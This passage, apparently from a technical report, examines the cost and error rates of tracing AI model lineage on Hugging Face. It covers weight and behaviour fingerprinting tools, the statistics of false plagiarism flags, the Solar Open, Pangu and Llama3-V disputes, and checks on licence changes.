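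A small sample carries the same risk whenever the developer trained only a few of a model's layers. If none of the 100 sampled neurons is in those layers, the measured distance between parent and child is zero, and the Model Atlas program treats one of them as a duplicate.

The Model Atlas program's running time grows with the square of the number of models, while MoTHer's typically grows with the cube. Horwitz and colleagues report that the Model Atlas program rebuilds graphs of thousands of models in seconds. If both programs took one second for 1,000 models, then for 170,000 models the Model Atlas program would take about eight hours and MoTHer about 57 days.

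Choosing 100 neurons reduces the computation needed to compare models but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of data downloaded. Horwitz and colleagues still downloaded the models. Reading only selected parts of each file, as modelDNA does, would reduce both.

### Running the models

A behavioural test with 1,000 prompts per model would require 2.9 billion answers for the whole hub, each needing only one token. The tester can reuse the reference models' answers for every comparison, so using 57 reference models, as in Bench-B, would add only 57,000 answers.

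Using prompts on which the reference models tend to disagree could lower the total to about 725 million answers. In tests on Bench-B, Nikolić and colleagues found as many derivatives with about 250 of these prompts as with 1,000 random ones.

Getting the models into memory probably takes longer than running them. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads. For a model with seven billion weights and 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens, that is about 280 trillion operations, which a modern graphics card can do in a few seconds. But the tester first has to download all 15 gigabytes, which takes two minutes on a fast, one-gigabit-per-second connection. In Nikolić and colleagues' experiments, producing answers took nearly all the running time, presumably because the models were already on their machine.

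Downloading the 14 petabytes that the hub held in early 2025 would take about 130 days at ten gigabits per second, and the number of models on the hub has roughly doubled since then. Horwitz and colleagues call running every model on many inputs "computationally infeasible for millions of models". It is infeasible for a university group, but a large company could probably do it in a few months. Many models would also need a different test, because an image classifier or a game-playing program can't continue a sentence.

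### Doing the cheap checks first

These costs suggest working in stages, starting with the cheapest evidence and using the expensive tests only where they might change the answer.

| Stage | What the program reads | Rough total for 2.9 million models |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | tags and declared parents | 0.8 GB |
| File hashes | a short code for each weight file | a few hundred MB |
| Tensor shapes | the index at the start of each file | 145 GB, at 50 KB per model |
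| Sampled weights | selected blocks of each tensor | 290–870 TB |
| Behaviour | the whole model, then its answers | over 14,000 TB |

The metadata figure is scaled up from the 500 megabytes that Laufer and colleagues collected. The hub lists 1,000 models per request, so they needed only about 1,900 requests to list them all. Adding the text of the model cards took a separate request for every model and increased the data to around 10 gigabytes.

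Suppose a program has to place Elm, the quantized copy of Damson, but Elm's uploader didn't list a parent in the metadata. The file hash matches nothing because quantization changed the weights. The program uses tensor shapes to rule out every family with a different design, then uses sampled weights to identify Alder's family, and finds Damson by comparing Elm with the models in that family. It doesn't need to run a behavioural test, which it can reserve for models whose weights it can't compare.

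Several groups have built parts of this process. Programs have collected metadata for the whole hub, and Hugging Face compares file hashes to avoid storing duplicates. Wang and colleagues and modelDNA both check tensor shapes before comparing weights, but only on small collections. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to add behavioural tests and label them experimental. Running the full sequence across a whole hub is still a proposal.

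Cisco's toolkit is probably the closest existing tool. It discards reference models of a very different size, compares hashes of the main design settings, and then scores the remaining candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), its first database covered about 150 base models in 45 families, with model sizes from 135 million to over 70 billion weights.

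An early mistake can also decide the kit's final result. If two models' design settings match closely enough, the kit uses that match as the final score and reports a "Confirmed Match", regardless of their weights. It could therefore link OpenLLaMA to Llama, even though comparing their weights would rule out the link.

Cisco's kit avoids a similar problem by leaving tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, out of the final score. Help Net Security notes that StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, although neither descends from the other.

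A mistake in one model's metadata can also misplace its descendants. Suppose the maker of Birch names the unrelated Willow as its parent, and the program skips weight comparisons for any model with a declared parent. The program then puts Birch in Willow's family. It also puts Fir there, because Fir's maker correctly names Birch as the parent, along with every later model made from either of them.

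Filters can also lose true links. If five stages each keep 95% of the true links and their errors are independent, about 77% remain. A shape filter, for example, would lose SOLAR-10.7B's link to its parent because SOLAR has added layers. A program can reduce these losses by using early stages to rank candidates for testing rather than discard them, and by running the full test on a random sample of the models it would normally skip.

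That caution would reduce the already modest savings. Even if the program trusted every declared parent, it could skip the weight comparison for only about 30% of models and would still have to read 200 to 610 terabytes.

### What stays out of reach

Even with enough money and machines, some models would stay off the map. A gated model is visible on the hub, but users must accept the owner's terms before downloading it, so a program needs an account with permission for each one. Private models don't appear in public listings. If a developer makes a public model from a private one, the map will miss the private parent and can show a more distant ancestor at best.

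Deleted models leave a similar gap, and nearly 5% of the source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified were gone. They mention that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a missing parent's weights from its fine-tuned descendants. This could restore some important ancestors, but only if someone already knows which models descended from them.

File formats also limit coverage. modelDNA reads safetensors and GGUF files, which made up over 90% of the hub's storage in 2025. It can't read repositories that have weights only in PyTorch's older .bin format, so its developers had to leave out 4 of the 41 base models they had planned to include. It also can't unpack two common 4-bit formats, GPTQ and AWQ.

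The tool may be able to read a much smaller share of models than of storage. Longpre and colleagues could get a model's size from the hub's safetensors field for only 23.6% of models. If that share applied to all 2.9 million, about 680,000 would have the field. The number of readable models is higher, because the tool also reads GGUF and the field may be missing for some safetensors files. The estimate of 290 to 870 terabytes wrongly assumes that the tool can read every model.

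Configuration files are also often missing. SemFin started with 1,048,575 models, dropped the 533,095 that had no task label, and obtained configuration files for 61.9% of the rest. The share was 89% for language models but only 0.5% for vision models (366 out of 71,427). Many vision models do come with a config.json file, so the low figure may reflect an error in the collection. The missing files include those of private and deleted models, which the study doesn't count separately.

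Maps based on weights also have a large gap for adapters uploaded without the parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had more children than any other model on the hub. According to Horwitz and colleagues, most derivatives of newer image generators like Flux are adapters. A weight comparison would therefore miss most of FLUX.1-dev's children, although an adapter's configuration file usually names its parent.

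A model can also have an ancestor but get no match, because its root isn't in the reference set. modelDNA's 37 reference models are all language models, so a fine-tuned image generator would match none of them. The card for Cisco's fingerprint dataset on Hugging Face warns that new or rare designs may match no family until somebody updates the catalogue.

Adding references is computationally feasible. Wei and colleagues found 29,362 separate groups of models in the declared links. Using one reference model per group would take about 85 billion comparisons for the whole hub, 49 times fewer than comparing all pairs. Finding the right root for each group is difficult, especially if the root is private or deleted. Groups that consist entirely of undeclared models would not be among the 29,362.

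### Counting downloads instead of models

Covering the models that account for most downloads takes far fewer resources than covering most models. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day for each model. The last two columns below apply modelDNA's rates to their groups of models.

| Models | Share of models | Share of downloads | Time on one machine | Data read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
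| 2,875 | 0.15% | 49.6% | 4 days | 0.3–0.9 TB |
| 851,000 | 45% | 97.6% | 3.2 years | 85–255 TB |
| 1.88 million | 100% | 100% | 7.2 years | 188–564 TB |

One machine could therefore fingerprint the models behind half of all downloads in four days, if the tool could read them all. The middle row covers every model with at least 200 downloads. Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures suggest that this group is much smaller, at about 426,000 models, so the two sources must count downloads differently. By the 2026 figures, about 44,000 models accounted for nearly all downloads, and one machine could fingerprint those in two months.

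Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues point out that automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. A model's own downloads can also understate its influence. Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models with children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. A map limited to popular models could therefore leave out an obscure model that is an important link between them.

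Someone tracing a dangerous flaw could still reasonably start with the most downloaded models, because the flaw would reach most users through them. But a rights holder looking for a disguised copy can't assume the copy is popular.

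## Error rates when flagging undeclared derivatives

A program that traces where models came from can flag cases where its findings differ from what uploaders declared. Some flags only point to a field left blank, but others effectively accuse a developer of dishonesty, so an error rate that is harmless for blank fields can be damaging for accusations.

### Three kinds of flag

Suppose a program finds that Birch shares weights with Alder. What this implies about Birch's uploader depends on what the uploader wrote.

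An uploader who leaves the base_model field blank has made no false statement. The field is also blank for root models, and the uploader of a derivative may have forgotten to fill it in or named the parent further down the card. The flag should therefore indicate only that a parent seems to be missing. Bin Adil and Aamir follow this rule in modelDNA, which never reports a missing parent as an inconsistency.

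When an uploader lists the unrelated Willow as the parent of a model derived from Alder, the program needs evidence against Willow as well as a match with Alder to show that the entry is wrong. A failure to match Willow isn't enough, because added layers or heavy training can hide a true parent. Listing a grandparent is a different problem, because the entry is imprecise but still in the right family. Even a clear contradiction may be an honest mistake, such as a line left over from a copied model card.

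A flag is most serious when the developer claims to have trained Birch from scratch, because developers normally know which weights they started from. But the program also needs evidence that Alder came first, since the claim would be true if Alder's developer had started from Birch.

### How the share of derivatives changes the result

A hypothetical test finds 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The table shows its expected results for 100,000 models with no declared parent, assuming 60% are derivatives, and for 10,000 models whose developers claim to have trained them from scratch, assuming 1% of those claims are false.

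| | No declared parent | Claimed as original |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 60,000 | 100 |
| Derivatives flagged | 54,000 | 90 |
| Other models | 40,000 | 9,900 |
| Other models flagged | 400 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 48% |

The test is the same in both columns, but more than half of its flags against supposedly original models are wrong. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f, and a share p of derivatives among the models tested,

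$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Nobody knows p, the share of originality claims that are false, for either group. If p were 10%, 91% of the flags would be correct. If it were 0.1%, about 8% would be.

A lower false-positive rate would help, but for 95% of the flags in the right-hand column to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,100 original models.

The left-hand column has more false flags in total, 400 compared with 99. That matters less if each flag is a private suggestion to fill in a field, which the uploader of a root model can decline.

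### What 107 comparisons can rule out

No published test of a weight-based method comes close to measuring a rate of one in 2,100. On LineageBench, modelDNA matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of no errors would be (1 − f) multiplied by itself 107 times. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{107} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 2.8\%$$

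At that rate, with one comparison per model, only about a quarter of the flags against models claimed to be original would be correct. Showing that the rate is below one in 2,100 would take over 6,000 independent comparisons without an error.

However, the LineageBench comparisons aren't independent. Thakur and Khoury point out that descendants of one root aren't separate samples, so the number of independent roots matters more than the number of pairs. LineageBench covers six families, which form only 15 pairs of different families. Counting each family pair as one observation raises the upper limit to about 18%. This count is deliberately harsh, and the true rate could still be close to zero, but the test can't establish that.

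Recall is also uncertain. modelDNA matched all 13 related models, but that result is compatible with a true recall as low as 79%, again assuming independence.

### Checking many candidates

The 1% in the example was the chance of wrongly flagging a model. If it were instead the chance of a false match in each comparison, checking more candidates would produce many more false flags. modelDNA has 37 reference models. If an original model had an independent 1% chance of matching each one, the chance of at least one false match would be

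$$1 - 0.99^{37} \approx 31\%$$

Among the 9,900 truly original models, this would produce about 3,100 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones.

The real increase should be smaller. Some reference models are related, so their false matches would tend to occur together. modelDNA also skips candidates with a different number of layers, which ruled out about two thirds of the pairs in its public graph. If it ruled out the same share here, about 12 candidates would remain, with an 11% chance of a false match. Keeping the overall risk at 1% with 37 candidates would require a false-positive rate of about one in 3,700 per comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir don't describe any correction for the number of candidates.

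*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* tested several methods on 100 models with a parent among the candidates and 100 without one, counting a model as derived if any candidate matched. With 50 candidates, the "recall" of REEF, which compares models' internal activity, fell to around 0.1. According to the paper, REEF classified many underived models as derived, so the figure is probably the share of underived models that it correctly cleared. If so, REEF wrongly flagged about nine in ten underived models. A false-positive rate of 4.5% per independent comparison would be enough to cause this.

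The precision and recall of the paper's own method, which judges all the candidates together, stayed above 0.97 for every number of candidates tested.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows that a very high similarity score can be almost no evidence that one model derives from another. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the dispute began on 1 January, when Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required them to train their models from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated.

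Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, the scaling factors that adjust signals between layers. These weights are usually positive and fairly close to one another, so almost any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine gives the correlation, which is −1 for these two lists.

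Sionic AI later made this correction itself in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The LayerNorm weights in the most similar layers of Solar and GLM have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of only 0.02. Microsoft's Phi, which was developed independently, gives nearly the same figures when compared with either model. INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, scores about 1.0 on both measures. The company concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another.

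Upstage responded on 2 January with a public session for about 70 industry and government officials. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints. Ko apologised the next day for raising the matter publicly before checking it further. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) also reports that the dispute ended with an apology and technical verification.

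Some of Upstage's arguments were weak too. Kim argued that because the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. But the accusation covered only those weights, so it provided no evidence about the rest. Kim also said that Solar shared 41% of its vocabulary with the other model, well below the 70% or more typical of related tokenizers. The 80,000 shared entries are 41% of Solar's 196,000, but 53% of the other model's 150,000. In any case, a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

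The training records were much better evidence. The ministry running the project judged originality by whether a team had started from random weights and could trace the whole training process, according to KoreaTechDesk. Kim's records showed large errors at first, then gradual improvement, as expected from training from scratch. Thakur and Khoury note that models already in circulation generally lack such records, which means many honest developers couldn't defend themselves this way.

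### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, and within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis accusing Huawei of copying Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), shows that the correlation of 0.927 between the two models is an average over four kinds of attention matrix, which scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. The background range of 0.3 to 0.7 comes from a comparison of only twelve models, in which some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

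The group suspected "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Yoon and colleagues found that the method still detected a strong similarity in a documented case, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had made from Qwen-1.8B. Upcycling can therefore leave such a pattern, but this result doesn't rule out the same pattern in models that share no weights.

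Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was its own work and that it had not continued training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder found an archived copy of HonestAGI's deleted analysis.

Five of the 27 independently trained pairs that Chen and colleagues tested scored above 0.927, which implies a false-positive rate of about 19% at that threshold. Even if every true derivative scored that high, a score above 0.927 should raise an initial 1% estimate of the chance of copying only to about 5%, and a 30% estimate to about 70%. These figures are rough because the two studies may have calculated the score differently.

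Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to a news report on the dispute (Zhang, 2025). That points to shared code, which a developer can use without copying any weights. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The notice and the denial can therefore both be genuine, and neither the notice nor the correlation settles where the weights came from.

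### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The Llama3-V dispute of 2024 was about a much more unusual resemblance. Days after a Stanford student team released Llama3-V, a model for images and text, people noticed similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, argued from details of the two designs that the students had taken the other team's work.

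Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, gave stronger evidence in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The team had scanned and labeled a collection of inscribed bamboo slips but never published the data. Llama3-V could still recognise the writing on the slips, and it made the same mistakes as the team's model.

An independently trained model would hardly ever share both MiniCPM's skill and its errors, so the false-positive rate for this clue must be tiny. One such clue can be stronger evidence than a high correlation that many unrelated pairs of models share. It still doesn't prove that the students copied weights, because training on MiniCPM's outputs might have passed on both.

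Two of the students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, soon admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to the other model's (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). They apologised for not verifying their model's originality and said they would withdraw it (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024). They also said that a third team member had written the code. They acknowledged the plagiarism more clearly than they explained how it happened.

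### How a tool should report a match

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA's reports with the Pangu and Llama3-V disputes in mind. The tool reports a match only when the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It also prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside each result so that readers can see whether a high score is unusual.

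Comparing the score with those of unrelated model pairs would have exposed the problem with the Solar accusation immediately, since the unrelated Phi scored just as high. But this helps only if the unrelated pairs are varied enough. HonestAGI also published background scores, but its sample of twelve models seems to have made high correlations look rarer than they are.

modelDNA's strongest statement is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model. It makes no claim about theft or intent, and anyone can repeat the comparison with the same version of the database. The label for inconclusive results, "same family, unresolved", is less careful. A reader could easily think the tool had established a family link, but the highest-scoring unrelated pair in LineageBench, at 0.66, would also receive this label.

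A probability of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of such matches are right, either. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to artificial models and warn that the exact values are less reliable than the rankings. Even perfectly fitted probabilities would depend on the share of related pairs in the data used to fit them. If that share was half, a result of 0.90 means that the evidence is nine times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. Among models of which only 1% are derivatives, the chance that the match is right would then be

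$$\frac{0.01 \times 9}{0.01 \times 9 + 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

In a group where 60% of models are derivatives, the chance that a flagged model is a derivative would be 93%. A single threshold therefore can't suit both a search for missing parents and a check on claims of originality. For that chance to reach 90% in a group where only 1% are derivatives, the tool would have to report a score of about 0.999. Requiring that score would exclude some clear derivatives, since the lowest scores in LineageBench were 0.998 for community fine-tunes and 0.943 for official chat versions.

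### The cost of missing derivatives

The argument for a strict threshold is that a false accusation can harm a developer's reputation within hours, while a missed derivative changes nothing. Thakur and Khoury warn that companies could use lineage scores for unfounded infringement claims. They recommend combining the scores with release records and human review before drawing conclusions.

Missing a derivative can also cause harm. If Alder has a dangerous flaw, overlooking its derivative Fir leaves Fir's users exposed, while checking an unrelated model by mistake wastes only a little work. A strict threshold also tends to miss the derivatives that their makers changed most, including deliberately disguised ones.

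The best threshold depends on how the two errors compare. If q is the true probability of descent, flagging a model makes sense when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where the C values are the costs of a false flag and a missed derivative. A threshold of 0.90 is right if a false flag is nine times as costly as a miss. For someone tracing a flaw, a miss might be nine times as costly, and the threshold should then be 0.10. That person would want to see all of modelDNA's inconclusive results and some of its rejections.

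A public accusation needs a second test, not just a stricter threshold on the same score. In the example with 10,000 models claimed as original, suppose a second test with the same error rates checks all 189 flagged models, and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 81 derivatives and one original model would remain flagged, so nearly 99% of the flags would be right, but recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Two tests based on the same kind of weights might share many of their errors, so training records would be a better second check than another similarity score.

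If the field is blank, a private suggestion to the uploader is reasonable, like the edits Librarian Bots proposes. If the evidence contradicts a named parent or a claim of originality, the developer should have a chance to explain and show records before anyone publishes the result. Ko apologized for skipping a similar step.

### Licence changes as a separate check

When a model declares its parent, a program can make a first check for possible licence problems by comparing the two models' licence fields, without comparing their weights. Laufer and colleagues did this for 320,065 parent-child links and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

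Some licence changes look suspicious. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it restricts certain uses, such as sexually explicit content. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model lists a different licence, it most often lists Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Other uploaders replaced a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use with one that allows it.

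Laufer and colleagues say that such licence changes might violate the parent's terms, but they counted changes rather than violations. A permissive licence often lets developers release derivatives under different terms, and an owner can choose a new licence for a derivative of their own model. The uploader may also have had separate permission or picked the wrong licence from a list. The check can also miss violations, because a derivative with the same licence as its parent can still break that licence's conditions.

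A match between two models' weights doesn't by itself show a breach. Many licences allow derivatives, so someone would have to check whether the developer met the parent's terms. A derivative may also break rules that aren't in the licence. If Solar Open had been a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, it would have broken the Korean project's requirement to train from scratch, even if Zhipu's licence had allowed it.
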